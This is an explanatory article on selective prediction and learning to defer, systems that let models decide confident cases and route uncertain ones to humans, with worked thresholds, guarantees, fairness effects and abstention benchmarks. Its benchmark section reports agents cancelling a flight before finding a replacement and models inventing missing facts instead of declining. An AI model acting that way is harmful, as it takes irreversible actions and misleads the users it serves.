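# AI systems that decide confident cases and send only uncertain ones to humans

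## How the work is divided between machine and human

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. The remaining cases, which are the minority, can go to a person to decide. Learning to defer is a more elaborate version in which engineers train the system to judge, for each case, whether the model or a particular human is more likely to be right.

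Organisations usually divide work this way because they have too many cases for people to review. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, give the example of online merchants with thousands of purchases a day. A model handles most of them, and fraud analysts, whose time is limited, review the hardest, perhaps 5%. Social media companies do something similar with posts. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and separate software that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team. The human share of that work is falling. Bloomberg, in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), reported that Meta would soon cut back on outside moderators, though according to the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people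 still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. In medical screening, software can clear the scans it scores as almost certainly healthy and leave the rest to a radiologist. In essay scoring, a program can grade the scripts it scores with confidence and send the unusual ones to a human marker.

### One case, from score to queue

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a system of this kind that is simple enough to follow by hand. It sorts photographs from camera traps in the Serengeti. Movement nearby triggers the cameras, but heat or wind often sets them off too, and about seven pictures in ten contain no animal. There are too many pictures for rangers and scientists to go through, so the machine separates the empty ones from the rest before anyone tries to name a species.

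A group of trained models gives each picture a single score between 0 and 1, which represents their confidence that an animal is present. If the score falls between two cut-offs, θ₁ and θ₂ (inclusive), the picture goes to a human, whose label becomes the system's answer. Otherwise, the system uses the machine's own label.

A yes-or-no task has two cut-offs because a score near 0 indicates as much confidence as a score near 1, and the doubtful cases lie somewhere in between. Most writers describe the same rule with a single "threshold", meaning the confidence level above which the machine decides alone.

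Bondi and colleagues choose the cut-offs by trying possible pairs from a grid on pictures with known answers. They keep the pair that gives the machine and human together the highest accuracy, subject to a cap on the share of pictures that people must look at. They settled on sending people about 1% of pictures, or about 50 from a memory card of 5,000. Over a month, people would look at about 1,000 pictures instead of 109,000, which the team estimates would take no more than about three hours instead of 302. The 302-hour figure somewhat overstates the saving because it allows ten seconds for every picture, while the team estimates that an easy picture takes one second. At that faster rate, people could check the whole month's pictures in about 33 hours, which is still roughly ten times as long as with the machine's help.

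### The basic terms

On the test set of about 150,000 pictures, the rule sent 1,297 deferred cases to a human. The other 148,700 or so were automatically decided cases, which no human reviewed. Coverage is the share of all cases that the machine decides alone, here a little over 99%. The deferral rate is one minus coverage, here just under 1%. The deferral policy is the rule that assigns each case to machine or human, whether an engineer sets it by hand or a program learns it from data.

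A system can decide a case automatically without taking any visible action. Meta says that when a user reports a post and the software can analyse it, the technology will automatically take action "or not". If the post stays up and no person has read the report, that is a machine decision, just as an automatic deletion would be.

Selective risk is the error rate among the cases the machine decides automatically. In the camera-trap test, the machine was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept, so selective risk was 2.2%. The policy sent humans the pictures on which the machine was weak, where its own answers would have been right only 57.7% of the time.

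Most of the machine's mistakes were on pictures that nobody checked. If the figures are read as plain shares of images, the machine was wrong on about 550 deferred pictures and about 3,300 unchecked ones. Its error rate was much higher on the deferred pictures, but there were more than a hundred times as many unchecked ones. The same pattern will hold for any system with very high coverage unless its selective risk is tiny.

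These systems also make two kinds of error, and in most fields that use them, the difference between the two matters more than the total. A false positive is a negative case that the system labels positive, such as an empty picture labelled as an animal or a healthy patient called back for more tests. A false negative is a positive case that the system labels negative, such as a picture of a hidden leopard labelled as empty or a missed cancer. Accuracy alone is a poor guide when prevalence, the share of all cases that really are positive, is low. If one scan in a hundred shows disease, a program that declares every scan healthy is right 99% of the time but finds nobody who is ill. Bondi and colleagues guarded against this when they chose their cut-offs by giving equal weight to the share of animal pictures and the share of empty pictures that the system got right.

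Prevalence can also differ between the whole stream and the human's queue. About 30% of all camera-trap pictures contain an animal, compared with 46% of the deferred pictures (603 out of 1,297). The human reviewer also sees hardly any easy pictures.

### What makes a case uncertain

A low confidence score can have quite different causes, and some cases that ought to produce one do not. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, sort the reasons for withholding an answer into ambiguity and novelty. (To "reject" a case, in this literature, is to decline to answer it. It has nothing to do with turning down an applicant or a payment.)

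A case is ambiguous when it falls in a region of the data where the model cannot recover the right answer. The information may be missing, as when two patients have identical test results but only one is ill, or the model may be too simple for the pattern, like a straight line fitted to a curve. More data of the same sort fixes neither problem. A case is novel when it looks unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor broke, the world changed after training, or someone built the input to fool the model.

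The distinction between novel and ambiguous cases affects where engineers put the rule that sends cases to humans. They can put a filter before the model that compares each case with the training data and diverts unusual ones before the model runs. This suits novelty, but the filter cannot detect when the model scores two answers almost equally, because it has no access to the model's output. They can instead put the rule after the model, as Bondi and colleagues did, and use the model's own score. This detects ambiguity and is easy to add to an existing model, but the result is only as good as the score. Engineers can also train the predictor and the rule together as one model, which can perform better because each part adapts to the other, but is harder to engineer.

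### When the machine's answer is final, and when it is only advice

Hendrickx and colleagues define a model with a reject option as a function that returns either a prediction or the symbol ∅, meaning "rejected". The definition doesn't specify what people do with the output, so the same name covers two working arrangements that otherwise have little in common.

In one arrangement, the machine's answer is final for the confident cases, and people see only the cases that came back as ∅. The camera-trap system works like this. The moderation process described in Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) also worked this way, at least in outline. The software could remove a post if it was nearly certain that the post broke the rules, and it ranked less certain cases for human reviewers. The ranking also depended on how fast a post was spreading and how much harm it might do.

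In the other arrangement, a human decides every case, and the machine offers no advice when its confidence is low. For example, a radiologist reads every scan, but only some scans come with a suggested diagnosis. This is a decision aid with a reject option. It may make the radiologist better or worse at the job, but it does not reduce the number of scans the radiologist has to read.

When the machine's answer is final, a confident mistake takes effect without human review. When the answer is advice, a person can catch the mistake but does not always do so. Bondi and colleagues cite an experiment in which clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate after they received incorrect advice. People who receive only deferred cases also stop seeing the easy ones, whereas people who decide every case still see the full range.

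What follows is mainly about systems that close cases by themselves. Some of the experiments on human behaviour test advisory systems instead, so their results should be applied with care to systems that close cases. Bondi and colleagues raise the same problem in the other direction. They studied what to tell people about deferred pictures, and they doubt that their specific findings would hold for decision aids.

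Real systems can combine deciding with advising. Leitão and colleagues note that fraud analysts use the model's score as one of several pieces of information when they judge a purchase. The model therefore advises on the doubtful cases, but it still decides the confident ones alone, without an analyst seeing them.

### From rejected characters to the person who receives them

The idea began with reading machines. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a design for recognising characters on business documents such as cheques (reprinted in Ashok Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). Worn printing and electrical noise meant that the signal from a 4 could resemble the signal from a 9. Chow's design had one channel for each possible character and another for rejection, and a final stage compared the channels and picked one.

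To decide when the machine should reject a character, Chow assigned a penalty to every outcome. The penalty for rejecting a character was higher than for reading it correctly and lower than for misreading it, usually much lower, because undetected errors were the most serious concern in such a machine. The penalty could also vary with the mistake. Misreading a four as an asterisk might do less harm than misreading it as a nine, presumably because an asterisk in the middle of a sum of money is easier to notice than a wrong digit.

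Chow's 1957 paper already included a reject option, and VisionBib's *General Character Recognition Issues*, a bibliography of the field, credits that paper with introducing it. Many later papers instead date the option to Chow's second paper on the subject, published in 1970. The 1970 paper added an account of the trade between errors and rejections, under a rule that rejects a character when even its most probable reading is not probable enough. Chow pointed out that the trade is seldom one for one, because tightening the rule rejects some characters the machine would have read correctly along with those it would have misread. The same happened with the camera-trap system, where the machine already had the right answer for more than half of the pictures it sent to a human.

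Chow mentions only a rescan or "manual inspection" for rejected characters. His mathematical model includes a penalty for rejection but not the inspector's accuracy, and later work continued to omit it for decades. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, complain that rejection learning "completely ignores the downstream experts" who will decide the rejected cases.

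*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017, revised 2018) introduced what it called learning to defer, in which the penalty for passing a case to a human depends on the errors the human would make on that case. The older method applied a fixed penalty to every case passed on. The paper explains the reason for the change with a doctor and a skin-cancer model. Suppose the model is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment. A system that relies only on the model's confidence will send all of these to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patients would do better with the model's uncertain answer. Conversely, if the doctor knows a disease thoroughly, deferring may be better even when the model is fairly sure.

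Fairness can also affect which cases the model should send to a human. Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor's judgements are more biased against a group of patients than the model's, the model should defer to the doctor less often on patients from that group, even when its confidence is low.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes the classical theory of rejection as a special case of the newer approach, learning to defer. The classical theory assumes that whoever receives the case is always right. That was probably close enough to the truth for a clerk reading a smudged cheque, but it is a much stronger assumption about a radiologist looking at the most difficult scans of the day. Designers who drop it need evidence of how good the human is, and on which cases.

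## The confidence threshold

Chow's penalties determine where the threshold should be. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and c for passing a case to a person. Suppose the model gives its top answer an accurate probability p. If the model decides the case, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the average penalty is 1 − p. The penalty for deferring is always c. The model should therefore decide only when 1 − p is at most c, which means p is at least 1 − c. If a mistake costs a firm £100 and a review costs £5, then c is 0.05 and the threshold is 95%.

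In a yes-or-no task, the same rule produces two cut-offs, like those in the camera-trap system. With c = 0.2, an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the machine answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, no when it is below 0.2, and defers in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer, so the model's probabilities only need to fall on the correct side of the cut-offs. If c is 0.5 or more, the machine never defers, because one of the two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5.

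The cut-offs stop being symmetrical when one mistake is worse than the other. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form, which compares the penalty for deferring with the expected penalty for the best available answer. Suppose the penalty is 10 for missing a disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for a deferral. Clearing a patient who has a 2% chance of disease carries an expected penalty of 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, the same as deferring, so the machine should clear only patients whose chance of disease is 2% or less. It can recall a patient without human review once that chance reaches 80%.

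The number c has to cover the reviewer's time, the delay and any mistakes the reviewer makes, and many organisations can't put a figure on it. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask the reader to imagine pricing an autopilot's handover to the driver. An organisation can instead cap the selective risk and seek the highest coverage under that cap. Or it can fix the coverage, perhaps because its reviewers can read only 1,500 cases a day, and seek the lowest risk. Franc and colleagues proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, in which the machine ranks cases by expected error, decides those below a cut-off and defers those above it. If many cases tie at the cut-off, the machine may have to choose among them at random.

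### Five bands of cases

In an invented example of this trade-off, an organisation sorts 10,000 cases into five bands by the model's confidence, from A (most confident) to E (least). The last two columns in each row show what happens if the model decides all the cases in that band and the bands above it.

| Band | Cases | Machine error rate | Human error rate | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
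| A | 5,000 | 0.5% | 1% | 50% | 0.50% |
| B | 2,000 | 2% | 3% | 70% | 0.93% |
| C | 1,500 | 8% | 6% | 85% | 2.18% |
| D | 1,000 | 20% | 12% | 95% | 4.05% |
| E | 500 | 40% | 25% | 100% | 5.85% |

At 85% coverage, the machine makes 25 errors in band A, 40 in band B and 120 in band C, for a total of 185 errors in 8,500 cases, or 2.18%. The human column gives a person's error rate on the same cases. A plain confidence threshold does not take this human error rate into account.

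The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage and is the standard way to show how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If the confidence scores were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at 5.85%. If they were perfect, all 585 errors would have the lowest scores, and selective risk would stay at zero until coverage reached about 94%. Real curves lie between these two.

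Under Chow's rule with c = 0.1, the machine decides bands A, B and C, where it is wrong less than 10% of the time. The 185 errors count 1 each and the 1,500 deferrals count 0.1 each, for a total loss of 335. The total would be 365 if the machine stopped after band B, and 435 if it also decided band D.

A cap on selective risk can give a quite different result. Suppose the organisation sets the cap at 3%. The error rate across bands A to C is 2.18%, so the machine can also decide about 410 cases from band D, where it is wrong one time in five. The many easy cases in band A keep the average within the cap. A manager who sees only the 3% average would not know that the machine has a 20% error rate on some of the cases it decides.

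### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The example gives the error rates, but in practice engineers have to estimate them from held-out data, cases with known answers that they did not use in training. A threshold can look safe on such a sample by luck.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for that luck. The user chooses a maximum error rate and a small probability, δ, that the guarantee fails. The program sorts the held-out cases by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle and counts the errors among the cases above it. It then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. If the true rate were as high as this bound, the probability of seeing so few errors would be only δ. If the bound is below the maximum, the program lowers the threshold to admit more cases. If not, it raises the threshold. It keeps halving the range, about 13 times for 5,000 cases. Each attempt is another chance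 of a lucky result, so the program divides δ by the number of attempts.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was wrong on about 6.5% of them. They set the thresholds on about 5,000 pictures, with a δ of one in a thousand, and tested them on another 5,000. With a target of 1%, the network decided 78.6% of the test pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it decided 96% and got 4.86% of those wrong. On the much larger ImageNet collection, they could guarantee a 2% error rate with the network deciding almost 60% of the pictures, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among its top five guesses.

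The choice of confidence score made a large difference on ImageNet. The simplest score is the network's highest output. A more elaborate one measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. At 60% coverage, the network's top guess was wrong 10% of the time with the simple score and more than 20% with the elaborate one.

Guarantees of this kind need a lot of labelled data. If 30 checked cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence), and it takes about 300 error-free cases to lower that bound to 1%. In the five-band example, a random sample of 1,000 cases would include about 850 from bands A to C, with 18 or 19 errors. With 18 errors, the upper bound is about 3.1%, so the organisation couldn't certify a 3% cap at that threshold, even though the true selective risk is 2.18%.

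Much of the recent work uses conformal methods, which derive guarantees from scores on held-out cases. These methods don't assume a particular data distribution, but they do assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Conformal risk control, the best-known version for limiting losses from errors, requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold increases. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains why the standard theorem for this method does not directly apply to the error rate among accepted answers. Lowering the threshold may admit a right answer, which reduces the error rate, or a wrong one, which raises it.

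A method named LEC (linear expectation constraints) deals with this by keeping a running total. For a target error rate α, each accepted wrong answer adds 1 − α to the total and each accepted right answer subtracts α. At a target of 5%, 19 right answers cancel one wrong one. If the total is zero or less, the error rate in the sample is within the target. LEC then chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers while passing a slightly stricter form of this test. This choice partly favors thresholds that passed by chance. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which the chosen threshold exceeds the target error rate on new data.

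Wang and colleagues start instead from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe with some margin, then loosen it to admit only a limited number of further cases. On three question-answering tests, this let the model answer more questions than the safe threshold alone, though the method was conservative when the margin was small. Their guarantee is weaker than Geifman and El-Yaniv's in one respect, because it covers the average over many repetitions of the calibration. The error rate at the particular threshold an organisation ends up with may therefore exceed the target.

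Some conformal methods produce a set of possible answers instead of one. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to accept a case and another to control the size of the set. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, defer some cases and calibrate the sets only on the rest, so that the guarantee applies to the cases the system keeps. Without deferral, one standard image model gave more than 15 possible labels for a fifth of the pictures. A list like that might help a person choose, but the system can't use it to decide a case by itself.

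### Confident errors

At 85% coverage, the five-band system sends out 185 wrong answers that no human has seen, and 25 of them are in band A. If the organisation cut coverage to 50%, people would read 5,000 cases, but those 25 errors would still go out unseen. The only threshold that would send them to a person is one that defers every case. A guarantee limits the number of confident errors without identifying which answers are wrong.

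Better scores would help only up to a point. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) splits the gap between a real risk-coverage curve and a perfect one into five parts: randomness in the data, the limits of the model, faulty ranking, small samples, and a remainder. In its experiments, randomness and limited models produced large gaps. Even exact probabilities would not remove the part caused by randomness. If 100 cases each have a 99% chance of being positive, on average one will be negative, and nothing in the data shows which one.

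### Scores that misstate the odds

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the cases to which it gives 90% confidence. Chow's rule depends on good calibration, at least near the cut-off. Suppose c is 0.05, so that the machine should decide only bands A and B, at a total cost of 215. If the model's confidence in band C is 97% but its accuracy there is only 92%, the machine will decide band C as well, and the total cost will rise to 260.

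Choosing the threshold from measured errors avoids this problem. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that the score then only needs to rank the cases sensibly and need not be a true probability.

Recalibration can repair a threshold set by Chow's rule by bringing a model's probabilities into line with how often it is right. Temperature scaling, a common method, does this by making the probabilities more or less extreme. But *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis, proves that adjustments which leave the cases in the same order cannot narrow the gap to the perfect curve, because any wrong answer that ranked above a right one still does. A vendor who reports better calibration has therefore not shown that the system makes fewer errors at the same coverage.

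### When the cases change

All these guarantees depend on future cases resembling the held-out ones. They can fail even if the machine stays equally accurate within each band. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 cases move from band A to band C, perhaps because a new group of customers arrives. Coverage is still 85%, and a manager who watches only the deferral queue would still see 1,500 cases. But the machine's errors on the cases it decides rise from 185 to 335, which raises selective risk from 2.18% to 3.94%.

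In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set one threshold to keep errors below 10% and then moderately changed the mix of question types. Errors exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials.

A change can also alter the error rates inside the bands. A new scanner or a new type of fraud can produce novel cases that the model scores with high confidence and gets wrong. An engineer can restore the guarantee by recalibrating on fresh labelled cases, as Salem and colleagues did after changing the wording of their prompts. Someone must first notice the change and label cases that the model would otherwise have decided alone.

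### Unequal effects on groups

An average can also hide a high error rate in one group. If 250 of the cases in band A come from one group, and that group has 15 of the band's 25 errors, the group's error rate is 6%, while the band's average is 0.5%.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that thresholds can make such differences worse. They used five datasets in which models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients matter most because they may be undiagnosed and untreated.

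As the threshold rose and the models decided fewer cases, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The group with the lowest accuracy gained much less. On MultiNLI, where models judge how two sentences relate, deciding only the most confident 50% of cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, where models judge hair colour from photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. In that group, the model's most confident answers were the most likely to be wrong.

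Jones and colleagues explain this by placing every answer on a line, with confident wrong answers at one end, confident right answers at the other and doubtful ones in the middle. Raising the threshold removes the middle and leaves the two ends. If a group's answers form a roughly symmetrical hump centred on the right side, the share of remaining answers that are right grows as the threshold rises, and if the hump is centred on the wrong side, that share shrinks. They prove that, for a broad class of symmetrical curves, a threshold raises accuracy on the remaining answers for a group that starts above 50% and lowers it for one that starts below.

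One tested remedy is to train the model to do as well as possible on the group where it performs worst. In that test, the groups then started from similar accuracy, and raising the threshold helped them all. But this method requires group labels in the training data, which organisations often don't have.

Salem and colleagues instead set separate thresholds for different subjects and levels of difficulty. On a set of school science questions, two models stayed within the error limit in all 500 trials, but coverage dropped by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, one of the two withheld every answer and the other still slightly exceeded the limit in its worst group. Small groups have too few labelled cases to certify a threshold, so Salem and colleagues set no separate threshold for a group with fewer than 30.

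Other researchers worry that the machine sends some people to a human too often. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a confidence threshold withholds answers most often for the smallest subgroups, because there is less data about them. It proposes deciding those cases consistently with the broader groups the subgroups belong to. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) give the example of loan applicants with thin credit histories. These applicants go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get, even if they are just as creditworthy as others. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act. They think it is legally safer to show the loan officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, though they say it is unclear whether this leads to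 better decisions. In their examples a person always makes the final decision, but their objection to putting cases on two separate tracks applies at least as well where the machine decides cases itself.

A group with many confident errors needs more human review, while a group whose cases the machine defers too often needs less. An organisation needs to know both a group's selective risk and its deferral rate to tell which problem the group has.

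### Language models that can decline to answer

An engineer can still compute a confidence score from a large language model, such as the probability it assigns to its chosen option, and apply a threshold to that score. The guarantees described above were developed for scores of this kind. But a language model can also output "I don't know". An organisation that relies on such replies has no threshold to adjust and has to test the model to find out when it will produce them.

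*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly any better at declining than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse on average, and they often invented the missing information even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. A carefully written instruction helped somewhat. The models tested included GPT-4o and o1, which newer models have long since surpassed. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models carry internal signs that a problem has no solution, but their answers often don't mention this.

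The way tests are scored may contribute to overconfidence. Most tests reward a lucky guess and give nothing for declining, and *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that this reinforces overconfidence in training. Its own test of factual knowledge subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than it declined to answer. Its selective risk, the error rate among the questions it answered, was roughly 13%.

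Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it failed to get right, the lowest share of any model. This measure can make a model that often declines to answer look better than it is. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest share, at 8%.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abstain for the right reason. The researchers gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain, and then asked the same questions with the correct answer replaced by a wrong one. With the correct answer present, the models abstained on 0% to 63% of the questions. Removing it raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra.

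Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false if the correct answer was available. That seems too harsh, because a model that hasn't learned an obscure finding is right to decline. Their published rates imply that when the correct answer was available, Astra answered 37% of the questions and got about nine in ten of those right, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol answered almost all of them and got fewer than six in ten right. So Astra's abstentions removed many errors. But when no option was correct, Astra still chose one 26% of the time. Other language models wrote the questions and no expert checked them, so some of the options marked wrong may be defensible.

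Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, also have to stop at the right time. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version and stop or ask about the other. It must handle both correctly to score, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Some agents stopped too late. When asked to cancel a flight and book another, they cancelled first, found no suitable replacement, and only then reported the problem. Agents' skill at the tasks had little to do with whether they stopped at the right time, so Liu and colleagues do not expect greater capability alone to solve the problem.

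## Learning to defer

In the five-band example, the machine is more accurate than people in bands A and B, and people are more accurate in C, D and E, though only by two percentage points in band C. If people's time cost nothing, the best division would give A and B to the machine and the rest to people. This would produce 400 errors in 10,000 cases, compared with 585 for the machine alone and 445 for people alone.

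Engineers who use learning to defer try to find this kind of division for individual cases. To do so, they must estimate how likely the human is to be right on a case no human has seen yet.

### The system loss and the optimal rule

Most later work builds on the formulation that Mozannar and Sontag (2020) gave in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. It has two parts, a classifier h that produces an answer and a rejector r that decides who handles the case. If r(x) = 0, the machine's answer h(x) stands. If r(x) = 1, the human's answer m stands. With y as the true label, the loss for the whole system is:

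L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here E is the average over all cases, ℓ is the loss from the machine's answer, ℓ_exp is the loss from the human's answer, and 1{…} equals 1 when the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so L is the error rate of the machine and human together. If ℓ_exp is a constant c, the formula reduces to Chow's problem.

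The best rule follows from comparing the two options on a single case. If the machine decides, the expected loss is one minus the probability of its most likely answer. If the human decides, it is one minus the human's chance of being right. The system should therefore defer when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x),

where the maximum is over the possible answers. Suppose the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.80 and the human has a 0.75 chance of being right. The machine should decide. If the figures are 0.60 and 0.75, the human should. If they are 0.55 and 0.50, the case stays with the machine, even though the machine is very unsure, because the human would do worse. No single confidence threshold can produce all three decisions, since any threshold that sends the 0.60 case to a person also sends the 0.55 case.

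The human may have information that the model lacks, as when a doctor can examine the patient. The rule allows for this because it needs only the human's success rate on cases where the model's input is x. The extra information also means that a person can sometimes beat even a perfect model of the available data.

An organisation can set a fixed penalty, c₀, on each deferral to account for the human's time. The system then defers only when the human's chance of being right exceeds the machine's by at least c₀. If c₀ is 0.05, the system stops deferring cases in band C, because the human's advantage there is only two percentage points.

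### Training with an extra "defer" class

Training requires past cases, each with its true label and a human's answer. The label and the human's answer have to come from different sources, or the human will appear infallible. In the chest X-ray example from *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023), the label might come from a consensus of three or more radiologists, and the human's answer from one radiologist outside that group.

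Engineers can't easily train a network on the system loss because standard training methods need a slope to follow. The system loss counts mistakes, so a small adjustment to the network usually leaves it unchanged. Engineers therefore use a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more class. If there are K possible answers, the network produces K + 1 scores, and a standard formula called softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. If p_y is the share of the true label and p_⊥ is the share of "defer", the loss on one training case is:

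−log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_⊥

The first term of the loss shrinks as the true label's share rises. The second shrinks as the "defer" share rises, but it applies only when the human was right. Cases the human got wrong therefore train the network like an ordinary classifier, while cases the human got right train it to raise both shares, which compete with each other. On a new case, the system picks the highest of the K + 1 scores and sends the case to a person if that score is the one for "defer".

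With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, each answer's share settles at its true probability divided by 1 + P(m = y | x), where P(m = y | x) is the human's chance of being right. The "defer" share settles at P(m = y | x) divided by the same number. If the model's top answer has a 0.60 chance of being right and the human has a 0.75 chance, the top answer gets 0.60/1.75, or about 0.34, and "defer" gets 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43, so the case goes to the human. Dividing by the same number preserves the order, so the result always matches the optimal rule. A surrogate with this property is called consistent.

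A simpler approach is to train a classifier in the usual way, train a separate model to predict when the human will be right, and compare their outputs. But the classifier is then fitted partly to cases the human will handle anyway, which can make it less accurate on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with data from two groups, a classifier that can only separate classes with a straight line, and a human who is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups at once and matches neither well. If it is trained together with the rejector, the model that decides which cases go to the human, the larger group can be left to the human and the classifier fitted to the smaller one.

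In 200 simulated runs of a similar set-up, joint training with a modified loss that ignored the true label whenever the human was right beat the separate approach by 6.4 percentage points on average. Joint training with the standard loss, which is provably consistent, only matched the separate approach.

Another test of the method used real labels that crowdworkers had given to the small CIFAR-10 photographs. The simulated average worker was right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system reached 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for the separate approach, but it sent 48% of the pictures to people, more than twice the separate approach's share of about 21%.

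Human answers are expensive to collect, and Mozannar and Sontag had them for only 5,000 of the training pictures in their test. They trained a helper model on those 5,000 to predict whether a person would be wrong, which is easier than predicting the person's exact answer, and used its predictions for the other 50,000.

A system that defers to a fair human can still be unfair. In a test on offensive tweets, the classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets at a rate about 23 percentage points higher for African-American English than for other tweets. For a simulated human who was equally accurate on both kinds, the gap was 3 points. When Mozannar and Sontag combined the two by comparing confidence, the gap grew to 45 points, and joint training did not reduce it significantly.

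### Faults in the early losses

Under the formula for the ideal shares, the human's chance of being right equals the "defer" share divided by one minus itself. In the example above, this is 0.43/0.57, or about 0.75. But softmax allows the "defer" share to go above one half, which pushes the estimated chance above 100%. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick found that this happened on 39.4% of test pictures in a simulation. Even after they capped these estimates at 100%, the estimated and actual success rates differed by an average of 7.6 percentage points.

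The one-vs-all loss treats each output as the answer to a separate yes-or-no question, such as "Is this a cat?" or "Will the human be right?" Each answer is its own probability between 0 and 1, so the estimated chance that the human is right can't exceed 100%. With this loss, the average gap fell to 3.0 points. However, the probabilities of the different classes no longer have to add up to 1.

As with a plain threshold, inaccurate estimates do not harm the decisions if their order is right. Their values need to be accurate when an organisation wants to set a fee for human time or tell a reviewer how reliable people are on such cases.

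In 2022, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues showed in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that a fixed fee for deferral can also make both losses underfit, meaning that the classifier does badly even on its own training data. With a fee of c₀, the softmax loss gains an extra term that treats every label as slightly correct. Take a task with 100 classes, a fee of 0.1, and a case where the true label is certain but the human is wrong. The loss is then lowest when the true label gets only 10% of the probability and each wrong label gets 0.9%. The true label still comes first, but with a gap this small, a network trained on limited data can easily confuse it with another label.

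Narasimhan and colleagues avoid this by leaving the fee out of the classifier's training. One of their methods trains the system as if deferral were free, then defers when the machine's estimated error exceeds the human's by more than the fee. An organisation using this method can change the fee later without retraining anything. The other method freezes the classifier and trains only the rejector with the fee included.

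### When the model is too simple

Proofs of consistency assume that the network can represent any rule. Mozannar and colleagues tested a case where it can't, using data they built so that a linear classifier and a linear rejector could together make no errors. None of the earlier methods they tried found a good pair.

They also proved that no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a pair of straight lines that does even slightly better than a coin toss, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists think is false. This holds even when a perfect pair exists. The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, finding two straight lines such that the positive cases are exactly those on the positive side of both. Suppose the human always answers "negative". The rejector can use one line to send everything on its negative side to the human, and the classifier can apply the other line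 to the rest. An efficient algorithm for the deferral problem would therefore solve the older problem efficiently too.

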